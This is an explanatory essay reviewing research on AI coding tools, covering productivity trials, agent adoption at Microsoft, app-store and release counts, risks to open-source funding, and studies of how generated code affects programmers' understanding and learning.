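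In the example above, a time saving of 55.8% would require the model to succeed about 97% of the time. More likely, the developers spent very little time specifying and checking. The researchers had already written the specification, and the developers could see the automatic tests that the server had to pass. Code for small web servers is also common in the text language models learn from. The trial is good evidence about small, standard programs with a clear specification, but most professional work isn't like that.

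In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues studied ordinary work at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed large electronics manufacturer. The companies designed and ran the three experiments, according to MIT Sloan, where Demirer works. Each gave Copilot to a random subset of its developers before giving it to everyone. Across 4,867 developers, those with access completed 26% more tasks, counted mainly by pull requests. The standard error was 10.3 points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 46%. If people worked the same hours, 26% more tasks means about 21% less time on each, much smaller than the gain on the web server.

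Less experienced developers were more likely to adopt the tool and gained more from it. The results varied between the three companies, and each experiment was noisy on its own.

A randomised trial at Google, *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), gave engineers a more realistic company task and found that those with AI worked about 21% faster. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, list two other field experiments from this period that detected no significant change in merged pull requests: the *Dear Diary* trial and an earlier paper by Cui's team. The data are so noisy that even experiments with many developers can miss a real gain of this size.

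### METR's trial in early 2025

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested the tools in a much harder case. They recruited 16 developers who had worked for an average of five years on large, well-known open-source projects. The projects averaged ten years old and more than a million lines of code.

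Each developer listed jobs that needed doing, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. For each job, a random draw then decided whether the developer could use AI. Because developers had defined the jobs beforehand, splitting one job into three while using AI couldn't inflate the results. Developers recorded how long they spent, including time on changes that reviewers asked for, and most also recorded their screens. When they could use AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

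The programmers finished 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. Tasks done with AI took 19% longer, with a plausible range from 2% to 39%. The raw difference was 34%, but random assignment happened to put slightly harder tasks in the AI group, and the 19% figure corrects for that.

In the recordings, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information when they used AI. They spent more of it writing prompts, waiting for the model (4%) and reviewing or cleaning up its output (9%), and they were idle slightly more often. They accepted fewer than 44% of the model's suggestions, and most said they made major changes to the code they did accept. The 44% is close to the example's break-even point of 42% only by coincidence, because one job can involve many suggestions and the overhead of each is unknown.

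Becker and colleagues looked at 21 possible explanations and found support for five:

- The developers were too optimistic about when AI would help.
- They knew their projects very well, and AI slowed them more on the jobs they knew best.
- The projects were large and complicated.
- The model's output was often not good enough.
- The model lacked unwritten knowledge about how each project did things.

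Most of these explanations fit the time account. Someone who knows the code needs less time to do the work by hand, and a model without information about the project's conventions fails more often. The researchers treat the evidence for each explanation as suggestive because it comes from small subsets of the data. They found evidence against some obvious objections. The slowdown was similar for people who had used Cursor before, and developers mostly used models that were among the best at the time.

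The result comes from 16 people working in a setting that suits AI unusually badly, with tools that are now far out of date. Becker and colleagues warned that it didn't rule out large gains in small new projects, in unfamiliar code, or with later models in the same setting.

### Feeling faster while working slower

The developers in the trial took 19% longer with AI than without it. Before the trial, they had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterward they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

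Outside experts did no better. Economists predicted a cut of 39% and machine-learning specialists one of 38%, with a cash reward for accuracy.

The developers were reasonably good at judging which jobs would take longest. Their forecasts for individual jobs correlated with the actual times at .64 when they could use AI and .59 when they couldn't. But they were wrong about how AI affected those times. They could ignore AI on any job where it was allowed, and the labelled recordings show that they did so in 16% of cases. A developer who could tell when AI would save time would use it only then and lose almost nothing from having access. The slowdown therefore suggests that they often misjudged whether it would help.

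It isn't clear why the developers felt faster. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and people may confuse easier work with quicker work, but Becker and colleagues found only mixed evidence for that explanation. Developers couldn't easily compare their speed with and without AI, because the jobs varied so much and nobody does the same job twice.

### Developers who won't work without AI

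In August 2025, METR began a larger experiment with the same basic design, covering 57 developers and more than 800 jobs across 143 projects. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported the results in February 2026. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial, and their jobs now took 18% less time with AI, with a plausible range from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new recruits' jobs took 4% less time with AI, with a range from 15% less to 9% more, so neither result rules out no change.

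METR (2026) calls these data unreliable, mainly because the developers who expected the most from AI declined to take part. Many did not want to do half their work without it. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI.

In a hypothetical example, a developer has ten jobs that would each take an hour by hand. With AI, seven of them take 54 minutes each and three take 12 minutes each, which cuts the total time by 31%. If she submits only the seven slower jobs to the experiment, it measures a cut of 10%, and the researchers can't tell from the data that the other three are missing.

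METR had also lowered the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably drove away more people. Some developers dropped jobs after learning they couldn't use AI, and one completed none of the no-AI jobs. Others ran agents in the background while working on something else, and found it hard to say how long either task had taken. Some also said the quality of the finished work differed with and without AI, for example in how many tests they wrote.

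Most of these problems probably hide gains, so METR thinks its figures are more likely too low than too high. It believes that AI helped developers more in early 2026 than a year before, but describes its data as very weak evidence of how much more. The experiment has become hard to run because some developers refuse $50 an hour to avoid working without AI, which suggests that they find it useful. But developers in the first trial also liked their tools, even though the tools were slowing them down.

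### What programmers report about themselves

Surveys avoid the problem of refusals, because respondents don't have to give up AI tools. Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers about their gains from AI. Only 87 were software engineers, and the rest included academics, researchers, founders and managers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, which would mean 67% less time per task.

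METR also asked respondents how much more *valuable* their work had become, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. Gains in speed and value can differ because AI changes which tasks people take on. A researcher might have a model build an interactive dashboard in an hour that would have taken her a week. That is much faster, but she wouldn't have built the dashboard without AI, and her project may hardly need it.

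Even the lower figures are open to doubt. About 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so enthusiasts are probably over-represented. METR examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect public work from two of them, and concluded that both were exaggerating. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group. Knowing about the first trial may have made their estimates more realistic, or they may have given its results too much weight.

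Looking back at March 2025, respondents also estimated a 1.3-times gain in the value of their work. That month fell within the first trial, when AI was slowing experienced developers down. The two results don't contradict each other, because the groups did different work. METR knows of only one study that compared felt and measured gains in the same people, its own trial of 16 developers. It is unknown how far the gap between felt and measured gains has persisted with newer tools.

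### Coding agents at work in 2026

The best evidence on agents comes from Microsoft, where engineers began widely using Claude Code and Copilot CLI, a command-line version of Copilot, in January 2026. Murphy-Hill and colleagues had records of which engineers used these agents and how many pull requests they merged.

Nobody assigned the tools at random, so the researchers estimated what the adopters would have done without them. They compared engineers who started using the tools in the week of 5 January with engineers who never used either tool. They used 461 days of earlier data to learn how the two groups' output moved together, then predicted the adopters' output for the next 115 days. The adopters merged 24% more pull requests than predicted, with a plausible range from 14.5% to 33.7%.

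To test the method, the researchers ran the analysis as if the tools had arrived in October 2025, when they hadn't. The estimated change was −1.1%, which is indistinguishable from zero, as it should be if the method works. The gain also lasted, at 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a difference within the noise.

A second analysis compared each engineer's weeks with one another. Engineers merged 15% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on three days than in weeks when they didn't use one, and 50% more in weeks when they used one on five or more days. This comparison is weaker because an engineer who spends a week in meetings will use an agent less and merge fewer pull requests, even if the agent has no effect on output. Murphy-Hill and colleagues describe the pattern as an association for similar reasons.

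All three authors work for Microsoft, which sells AI tools and owns GitHub. Early adopters may also have differed from other engineers in ways that changed after January. Engineers may split their work into smaller pull requests when an agent makes each one easier to produce. The count doesn't show how good the code was, or whether anybody released it. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports that developers with AI write much more code without releasing as much new software.

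But the 24% may understate the effect of AI, because Microsoft's engineers had already had Copilot in their editors for several years. The comparison is therefore between agents and older AI tools, and it leaves out any gain from the older tools.

A study of other companies points to the same difference between generations of tools. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used records from 718 firms to compare those that adopted AI early with those that adopted it later or not at all. Pull requests rose by 5% after firms adopted coding assistants, an increase that could be due to chance, and by 23% after they adopted agents. These firm-wide averages include people who never opened the tools, so the effect on those who used them is probably larger.

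Models have kept improving since then. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published at the end of November, randomly gave people either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours to make the same program for training a model run faster. The people with Fable 5 matched the other group's final result after about 4.4 hours, which is 1.8 times as fast. Because everyone had AI, nobody had a reason to refuse, but the pilot can't show how either group compares with people working by hand.

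### Why juniors gain in one study and seniors in another

Cui and colleagues found that less experienced developers gained more from Copilot, but Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, found measurable gains only among senior developers. The researchers trained a program to recognise AI-written Python code and ran it on more than 30 million commits that 160,097 developers made between 2019 and 2024. They then compared the same American developers' output when they used more AI and when they used less. By the end of 2024, AI was writing about 29% of Python functions in the United States, and the researchers estimate that this raised the number of commits per quarter by 3.6%. Early-career developers used AI more often but got no measurable benefit.

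Heavier use can't explain the disagreement, because juniors used the tools more in both studies. Newer tools can't explain much of it either, since the data in both mostly predate coding agents.

The time account shows how both results could be right. Juniors take longer to do the work by hand, so they save more time when the model succeeds. But they may also write vaguer prompts and take longer to check the code. Suppose a senior needs 60 minutes to do a task by hand and 25 to write the prompt and check the code, while a junior needs 120 and 45. If the model succeeds 70% of the time for both, the senior saves 28% and the junior 33%. If vaguer prompts lower the junior's success rate to 40%, the junior saves less than 3%.

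How much juniors gain from these tools may depend on who else is helping them. At a company, colleagues often define a junior's task and review the result, and their time doesn't count against the junior's output. Someone contributing code on GitHub may have less of that support. Neither study tested this explanation. The studies also used different methods. The companies in Cui's study chose at random who got Copilot, whereas the developers in Daniotti's study chose when to use AI. If juniors there turned to AI mainly when a project was going badly, they would show little gain even if the tool helped.

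"Experienced" can also mean either years of programming or familiarity with a particular program. METR's developers had both, and they lost the most time on the tasks they knew best. The senior developers in Daniotti's data used AI more readily to try software libraries that were new to them. Senior developers take a long time to write unfamiliar code by hand, but they still know what to ask for and how to check it, so AI should save them the most time there.

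At Microsoft, mid-level engineers who used the tools three days a week merged 21% more pull requests, and junior engineers and senior managers gained more. People with less than a year at the company gained the most, though some of them were probably still settling in and would have sped up anyway. In a company survey, one developer doubted that juniors "who 'don't know what they don't know'" could use agents as well as seniors. The pull request counts don't support this doubt, but they don't measure how much reviewers had to correct.

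### Why the numbers cannot be averaged

Each study measures a different outcome against a different baseline, so the middle of their results would not be a reliable overall estimate.

| Study | What it counts | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Time to write one small program | Developers without Copilot | 55.8% less time |
| Cui and colleagues | Completed tasks | Colleagues who didn't have Copilot yet | 26% more |
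| Becker and colleagues, early 2025 | Time per real job | The same developers without AI | 19% more time |
| Daniotti and colleagues | Commits per quarter | The same developers when they used less AI | 3.6% more |
| METR's survey | People's own estimate of their speed | Their idea of working without AI | 3 times as fast |
| Murphy-Hill and colleagues | Merged pull requests | Engineers without agents, though many had Copilot | 24% more |
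| METR's fixed-task pilot | Time to reach a set result | People with an older model | 1.8 times as fast |

The choice of measure can reverse the answer even within one study. In METR's first trial, developers with AI took 19% longer to finish jobs, but they wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour they had forecast a job would take. A study that counted lines would have reported a gain.

Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed 45 papers on coding assistants and found 187 different measures of productivity or something close to it. A typical paper used about five. Researchers measured time most often, but they recorded it in seconds, hours or percentages, on scales from "disagree" to "agree", and through interviews. Some measured the time until a colleague approved a change, and others the time until it was merged, which comes later. Wittig and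 colleagues concluded that results on time can usually be compared only by direction (faster or slower), not by size.

Counting positive and negative results can also mislead. About 63% of the productivity results that Wittig and colleagues collected were positive, 10% were negative, and most of the rest showed no effect. Among results based on people's perceptions, 71% were positive, compared with 55% of those based on objective measurements. Part of that gap may come from how the questions are worded. Disagreeing with "My productivity is improved using the AI tool" could mean that productivity stayed the same or that it fell, so the answer can't show a loss.

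A better average would at least adjust for who the developers were and what they were working on, but the papers rarely make that possible. Of the 27 that set out to measure productivity, 12 didn't discuss any outside factor that might have affected the results. The other 15 mentioned 44 factors between them, 21 of which appeared only in METR's trial.

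## Does faster coding lead to more software that people use?

A merged pull request is only a step towards a program that somebody uses. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) also followed the later steps, for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site where programmers store and share code. They counted six things, from lines of code to releases, which are numbered versions of a program packaged for people to use.

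### Matching each adopter with a developer from the year before

The study covers three generations of tools. The first is code completion, which GitHub Copilot offered in 2022. The second is interactive agents, such as Claude Code, which edit files while the developer watches. The third is autonomous agents, which work on a task independently and then submit a pull request. The researchers identified Copilot users from Microsoft's confidential records and looked for traces of other tools in public projects, such as the instruction file that Claude Code reads.

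Developers chose when to adopt a tool, so the researchers used a matched event study. They lined up adopters by the week they started and paired each with a similar developer who never adopted it. In an invented example, a developer makes four commits a week, starts using an agent in June 2025 and later makes nine, a rise of 125%. Her match made about as many commits in spring 2024 and opened a pull request on the same date in June 2024. If the match's commits then fell by 10%, the estimated effect is an increase equal to 135% of her starting level.

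The match has to be active on that date because people often take up a tool at the start of a busy period. The researchers took matches from a year earlier because a developer in 2025 who shows no trace of using AI may still be using it privately. But the estimate then also includes the effect of anything else that changed for developers over that year.

The table shows the effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, when the first burst of experimenting was over.

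| Counted each week | Code completion | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | +1,628% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | +290% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +179% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +66% | +72% | +148% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | +53% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | Not measured | +30% |

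The paper's headline figures of 180% more commits, 50% more projects and 30% more releases are rounded sums of estimates for different groups of people. The code-completion estimates come from developers who adopted Copilot in 2022, and the others come from people who adopted agents in 2025.

The estimates for code completion, 36% for commits and 11% for pull requests, are believable because both fall within the plausible range of 6% to 46% from the randomised trials by Cui's team, which included Demirer. To check the method used for agents, the researchers applied it to two tools without AI. GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, had no lasting effect on commits, while Docker, which packages programs so that they run the same way on any machine, was associated with 23% more. Even if the whole 23% were bias, most of the 109% estimated for interactive agents would remain.

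The figures are averages of each developer's percentage gain, so people who write little code count as much as people who write a lot. If one developer goes from one commit a week to two and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but their combined commits rise by only 11%. With interactive agents, the least active quarter of developers made 217% more commits and the most active quarter 62% more. The total amount of software therefore probably increased by less than the averages.

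The release figures cover only developers who had published a release in the weeks before adopting an agent, about one in six of those who took up Claude Code. They therefore exclude anyone who published a first program with an agent's help. Releases rose by 29% among these Claude Code adopters, while the estimated changes for Copilot's interactive agent and OpenAI's Codex were close to zero.

### Weak links and an elasticity of 0.25

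Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking effect with the economic idea of weak links. When a product passes through several stages, speeding up one helps only until another becomes the limit. Somebody must still review each change, decide whether it belongs in the program, and judge when the program is ready to publish. If an agent writes thirty changes a week and the team can review only ten, twenty are left waiting.

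How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, or how easily one input can replace another. At zero, the inputs are needed in fixed proportions, as a car needs one steering wheel, and extra steering wheels are useless. At higher values, more of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next, so even a large supply of code makes up for very little missing human work.

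A simplified illustration shows what 0.25 implies. Suppose a single stage combines AI input and human effort, with equal weights, in a constant-elasticity production function:

```
output = (0.5 × AI^(−3) + 0.5 × human^(−3))^(−1/3)
```

The −3 is (0.25 − 1) / 0.25, where 0.25 is the elasticity. Both inputs start at 1, so output starts at 1. If the AI input doubles while human effort stays fixed, the AI term shrinks from 1 to 1/8, the bracket comes to 0.5625, and output rises to 1.21. With ten times the AI input, the AI term is almost zero and output is 1.26. Adding more AI can't raise output above 1.26, because the human half of the bracket doesn't change.

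| AI input | Output with equal weights | Output with the paper's weight of 0.75 on the earlier stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.43 |
| 10 | 1.26 | 1.59 |
| Unlimited | 1.26 | 1.59 |

The ceiling depends heavily on the elasticity. With equal weights, unlimited AI input would raise output by 26% at an elasticity of 0.25, by 100% at 0.5 and by 700% at 0.75. At an elasticity of 1 or more, there is no ceiling.

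Software passes through several such stages, and each one reduces the gain. Code completion led to 228% more lines of code. Applying the formula five times, with the paper's weight of 0.75, gives about 9% more releases, close to the 10% the researchers measured. The formula would also give about 9% if the amount of code were unlimited. Interactive agents raised releases by 20%, so by this reasoning they must also help at later stages, for example by summarising changes for a reviewer. Demirer and colleagues reach a similar conclusion and expect the gap between code and releases to narrow as AI takes over more of the review.

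The 0.25 is a rough estimate. The researchers chose the elasticity and the weight to fit five measured effects of code completion, and assumed that both were the same at every stage. They describe the result as suggestive. The formula also holds human effort fixed, but a programmer who types less can spend the saved time reviewing, which would raise the ceiling.

Releases may also have risen so little simply because some projects publish on a fixed schedule. A project that publishes every month may keep doing so with twice as many improvements in each version. Counting releases would then miss most of the gain.

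### More new apps, but no more use

App stores offer a more direct test, because they record when each app appears and give some idea of how many people use it. According to the research firm Sensor Tower, the number of new apps in Apple's App Store fell by 48% between 2016 and 2024, then rose by 30% in 2025 to nearly 600,000. *The Vibe Coding Effect?* (Tilley, 2026) reported that the number was 235,800 in the first quarter of 2026, up 84% on a year earlier. Appfigures, a rival firm, put the rise in new iPhone apps that quarter at 80%, and at 60% for Apple's and Google's stores together (AI Directory, 2026).

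Growth then sped up. Sensor Tower counted about 560,000 new App Store apps in the first half of 2026, twice as many as a year before (Sellers, 2026, *The number of new apps released in the App Store grew 30%*). Subtracting the first quarter leaves about 324,000 for the second, more than twice as many as in the second quarter of 2025. But downloads rose only 2% in the first half of 2026 (Mendes, 2026, *App Store added nearly as many new apps in H1 2026*).

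Demirer and colleagues added up how much people used each month's new apps in the apps' first three months. They measured use by ratings on Apple's store and by downloads on Google Play and the Chrome Web Store, which distributes browser extensions. Total use was roughly the same in 2024 and 2025 on Apple's store and Google Play. It fell on the Chrome Web Store, where it had already been falling before agents arrived.

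The number of new programs rose, though unevenly across platforms. New apps on Apple's store increased from 30,000–50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026. Google Play recovered from 42,000 a month in January 2025 to about 60,000, still half its level in mid-2020. New Chrome extensions grew from around 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000, but the growth began in 2024, before agents were common. There was no acceleration on SourceForge, an older site for desktop programs.

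The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86% during 2025. Most new apps attracted few users even before coding agents existed, and AI seems to have mainly added more apps of this kind. Demirer and colleagues argue that this also rules out the possibility that people benefited by switching to new apps that suit them better without using more apps in total.

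That last step is doubtful, because the number of apps that found an audience could have grown even as their share fell. If 14% of new iPhone apps got more than ten ratings in early 2026, compared with 21% a year earlier, then an 84% increase in new apps would mean about 23% more apps with at least a small audience. Some people may well have found something better among them, although total use did not grow.

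Downloads may be flat because the new apps are worse, or because people have no more time and attention to give them. Mehrotra (2026), in *Vibecoded apps are flooding Apple's App Store*, blames low-effort apps and says users are tired of sorting through them. Flat downloads alone can't show that, since people content with the apps they have would also download few new ones. Demirer and colleagues say their data can't separate the two explanations. They also had only about a year of data since agents became common, and new apps may need longer to find users.

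Mobile game revenue hints that attention and money are limited. Games are still the largest source of new apps, according to Appfigures, but 9to5Mac's *Non-gaming apps drove mobile spending growth in Q2* (2026) reports that mobile game revenue fell 4.5% over the year to the second quarter of 2026.

### What the stores can't count

The van manager's page would not appear in any of these figures because she runs it in a browser for one office and has no reason to publish it. Demirer and colleagues left Replit and Lovable out of their study because those tools' users are mostly non-developers, and they had no data on software that companies write for their own staff. The evidence on software use therefore leaves out most of what non-programmers build.

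For private tools, the number of users is also a poor measure of value. If a thousand people each build a tool that saves them two hours a month, they save 2,000 hours a month in total, but the stores record no downloads. The stores would also record none if everyone abandoned their tools after a week. The surveys and company figures described earlier show that many people build such tools, but they are poor evidence of how much time the tools save.

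Store counts also don't measure improvements to existing programs. If the makers of a popular map app use agents to fix bugs faster, no new app appears and downloads may not change, even though millions of people are using a better app.

### Apple's review

Apple checks apps before they go on sale. In 2024, it rejected more than 320,000 submissions as spam, copies of other apps or misleading, and removed or rejected more than 17,000 apps for bait-and-switch violations, according to TechCrunch's *The App Store is booming again, and AI may be why*. Sensor Tower's figures imply that about 460,000 new apps reached the store that year, but rejected submissions and new apps aren't strictly comparable, because a developer can submit the same app several times.

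Apple's app review hasn't held back the surge. Sensor Tower counts apps that reached the store, so Apple approved about twice as many in the first half of 2026 as a year earlier. Those 2024 rejections were for deception and copying, which also suggests why many unwanted apps get in, since an app can be honest and original even if nobody wants it. TechCrunch notes that critics such as the Apple commentator John Gruber have long wanted a dedicated team to look for scams among apps that are gaining popularity or earning a lot. Such a team would protect users from fraud, but it would hardly affect the thousands of new apps with fewer than ten ratings.

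### Does vibe coding weaken open-source software?

Most programs, including those that agents write, rely on open-source packages, which anyone may use and change, usually for free. Volunteers or small teams maintain many of them. Koren, Békés and colleagues (2026) argue in *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* that AI could reduce the supply of these packages even while making them easier to use.

Their argument is a mathematical model of developers and users:

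1. A developer pays to build a package, finds out how good it is, and publishes it only if the reward from users covers the cost of documenting and maintaining it.
2. A user picks a package, then works with it directly or has an AI agent do so.
3. Direct users reward the developer. They read the documentation, report bugs, spread the developer's reputation, and sometimes buy a paid version or hire the developer. In the basic version of the model, people who go through an agent bring no reward.
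4. AI also makes packages cheaper to build, because developers build software out of other software.

The outcome depends on whether the lower costs make up for the lost reward. Koren and colleagues calculate that when 70% of use goes through agents, building a package becomes about 12% cheaper, but the reward per user falls by 70%. The reward could fall by only about 11% without reducing the number of developers who build packages. In their model, the number of published packages falls by 70% in the long run, in line with the number of direct users. With the paper's preferred values, the calculated benefit to users falls by about 36%, even though each remaining package is easier to use.

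The result is much milder if people who use the package through an agent bring in some income. In the same example, developers would keep building at the old rate if each of these people brought in at least 84% as much as a direct user, or if 84% of maintainers' income came from sources that don't depend on how people use the package, such as grants or company contracts.

The paper's best example is Tailwind CSS, a popular package for styling web pages. Its downloads have kept rising, but its creator, Adam Wathan, reported that visits to the documentation had fallen by about 40% since early 2023 and revenue by close to 80%. Koren and colleagues also cite research showing that ChatGPT cut activity on Stack Overflow by about 25% within six months, compared with similar sites in places with limited access to it. Malo and colleagues counted 986 new questions there in September 2026, against a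 peak of 207,000 a month in 2014, though they note that the decline began years before ChatGPT.

Tailwind is one firm, and its revenue may have fallen for other reasons, such as models generating designs that customers used to buy. Koren's team later tested the mechanism more broadly in experiments with six coding models, according to an article excerpted in *Who cleans up after the vibe coding party*. They found that packages the models often recommended gained many downloads but little of the contact that maintainers depend on.

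The usual objection is that few maintainers have earned a living from visitors to their documentation. Many work for nothing, and companies pay for much of the rest. Koren and colleagues cite an estimate that organisations contribute $7.7 billion a year to open source, mostly as employees' time. They answer part of the objection by counting reputation and job offers as rewards, since those also come from being visible. They acknowledge that their model leaves out a separate market for business software, and that packages deep inside other programs may fare differently from those that users see. The predicted decline is smaller when maintainers depend less on direct users.

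Malo and colleagues' counts of new packages suggest that the supply of packages hasn't fallen so far. This is weak evidence against the argument, which concerns the long run. In the short run, while developers use AI but users still visit projects directly, the model predicts more projects that only their developers use. Malo and colleagues therefore recommend measuring whether people keep using and maintaining projects, as well as counting new ones.

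Many maintainers complain of a different problem, too many poor AI-written reports and contributions. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, said that 20% of the security reports the project received in 2025 were AI-generated junk, which volunteers spent hours checking. In *AI is destroying Open Source, and it's not even good yet*, Geerling, who manages more than 300 projects, describes a similar rise in poor AI-written contributions. This is another example of the weak-link problem, since agents can produce reports and pull requests far faster than volunteers can read them.

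The two problems need different remedies. Koren and colleagues propose a "Spotify for open source", in which AI companies would share subscription income with maintainers based on how often agents use their packages. Agents already identify the packages they load, so counting their use would be easy, though the companies would have to agree on a scheme. Such payments could help a firm like Tailwind, but they wouldn't give curl's volunteers more time to read reports. For projects with too many contributions, GitHub has added a setting that turns off pull requests, which also shuts out newcomers who might have become maintainers.

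## Do people who rely on generated code still understand it and learn?

The volunteers who review agents' contributions to open-source software can do so because they know the software well, often from years of writing it by hand. People who have a model write the code may not understand the resulting program, and they may not gain any lasting skill.

Suppose a programmer has an agent write the overlap rule for the van page. She understands the code if she can find the line that refuses a booking and say what would happen if it changed. She has learned something if she can write a similar rule for meeting rooms next month without a model. Either can happen without the other. An experienced programmer may be able to write such rules without ever reading this one, while a beginner may follow every line today and be unable to write it again in a month.

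### Students who barely recognised their own code

The 54 computer science students in *(Im)Paired Programming* had 50 minutes to build "zic-zac-zoe", a variant of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board in which each player places two symbols per turn. They were randomly assigned either a coding agent or a chatbot limited to short snippets. They didn't know they would be asked questions about the code afterward.

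A model then wrote 12 questions about each student's own program, and the students answered them without opening their files.

| Question | Agent users | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names appear in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two equivalent pieces of code is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece of your code for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen to the page if this code changed? | 74% | 75% |

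Agent users averaged 67% across the four kinds of question, and chatbot users averaged 84%. On the questions that asked students to recognise their own code from two options, agent users did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. Recognition is largely a test of memory, though, and a programmer at work can open the file. The gap on questions about what a piece of code is for matters more, because the students had the code in front of them. The two groups predicted the effect of a change equally well, perhaps because those questions were too easy or because agent users knew how the page behaved without knowing the code.

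Chatbot users finished less of the game, which might have made their questions easier. But agent users still understood their code much less well after the researchers adjusted for how much of the game each student had got right.

All the students then had 20 minutes to add a new way of winning, coloured symbols and a reset button, with only the limited chatbot to help. The agent group scored about four points higher out of 100, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers' statistical breakdown suggests that starting from better code raised agent users' scores by about 18 points, while understanding it less well lowered them by about 20. This is only suggestive, because students were randomly assigned to use the agent, but how well they understood their code was not randomly assigned.

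Agent users who put in less effort tended to understand less. Of the 27 agent users, 25 pasted requirements into their prompts at least once, and they averaged 65% on the questions. The nine who also translated requirements into code terms, for example by naming the page element they wanted, averaged 74%. Six students sometimes accepted the agent's changes automatically by typing their next prompt, and they averaged 62%. The seven who accepted changes file by file averaged 78%, still below the chatbot group's average, but they had also done better on the background quiz. The researchers treat all of these comparisons as exploratory because the groups are so small. The six students who asked the agent to explain the code had one of the lowest averages, 64%, perhaps because people ask for explanations when they are already lost.

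The agent hid differences in background skill, so a teacher or employer who saw only the finished game could not have told who understood its code. But across both groups, students who rated their own understanding higher did better on the questions, whereas the METR developers misjudged their own speed. Students who used the agent still preferred it.

The agent ran on GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. A current agent would need fewer prompts and corrections, which might leave students knowing even less about what is in the code. But it might also write code that is easier to follow, and agent users whose game logic was shorter understood it better.

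### Professionals, and the cost of later repairs

Students in a hurry may not be typical of people who rely on generated code. In *More Code, Less Understanding?*, Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues (2026) tested 69 people, including 14 professional developers and eight researchers. Participants had up to 75 minutes for each of two programming tasks, such as adding features to a Snake game. They could use any AI tools on one task and none on the other.

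The median share of the task that people completed more than doubled with AI. Participants then answered questions generated by a model about the code they had just produced. The median score was 87.5% with AI and 100% without. At least half of the people working without AI answered everything correctly, so harder questions might have revealed a wider gap. But people with AI usually had more code to explain, because they had finished more of the task.

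Finding faults is closer to what a programmer needs to do when something breaks. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) had 35 students, academics and professional developers write one short piece of Java by hand and another with a chatbot. The participants thought the study was about code quality and efficiency. The researchers then planted errors in the code, such as a plus sign changed to a minus, and asked participants to find them. On average, people worked 20% faster in code they had written themselves and found 11% more of the errors. Those who relied heavily on the chatbot and engaged little with the task understood significantly less.

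The chatbot was a small model that Oertel and colleagues ran on their own hardware. On one of the three tasks, it never produced a correct solution on its first attempt, so people had to work on its code, which may have helped them understand it. Each task also involved only one function, so the results may not apply to understanding a large program.

Still, the 20% gives a way to think about how later repairs offset the time a model saves. Suppose a programmer would take 60 minutes to write something by hand and takes 40 with a model. Each later repair takes her 30 minutes in code she wrote herself. If that is 20% less time than the same repair takes in generated code, the repair in generated code takes 37.5 minutes. The model saves her 20 minutes at the start, but each repair takes 7.5 minutes longer, so the third repair uses up the saving. She keeps the full 20 minutes if she never has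 to repair the code herself.

Not every study finds a loss. Oertel and colleagues cite an experiment with 21 people that found no major differences in comprehension between those with and without AI. In another, GitHub Copilot helped 15 people do more work on an existing program but did not improve their understanding of it. Studies this small can easily miss a modest loss.

### Learning a new library with a chatbot

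In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether people gain a skill they can use on other code. They recruited 52 developers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once, such as downloading one file while reading another. More than half had programmed for at least seven years. The developers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Everyone could search the web and read short explanations of the relevant ideas. A randomly chosen half also had a GPT-4o chat assistant, which could write the whole solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

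In Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), the group that used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, and the group that coded by hand averaged 67%. That is a gap of 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the hand-coding group's score, though most accounts describe it as "17% lower". The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is nearer 15 percentage points. People without AI scored higher at every level of experience.

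The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI finished it. Some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant, which used up much of the time it might have saved.

The widest gap was on questions about finding errors. The median person working by hand ran into three errors during the tasks, while the median person with AI ran into one. Shen and Tamkin think fixing those errors taught people how Trio works. For example, forgetting to wait for an operation to finish produces a warning, and getting rid of the warning requires understanding what waiting means in Trio.

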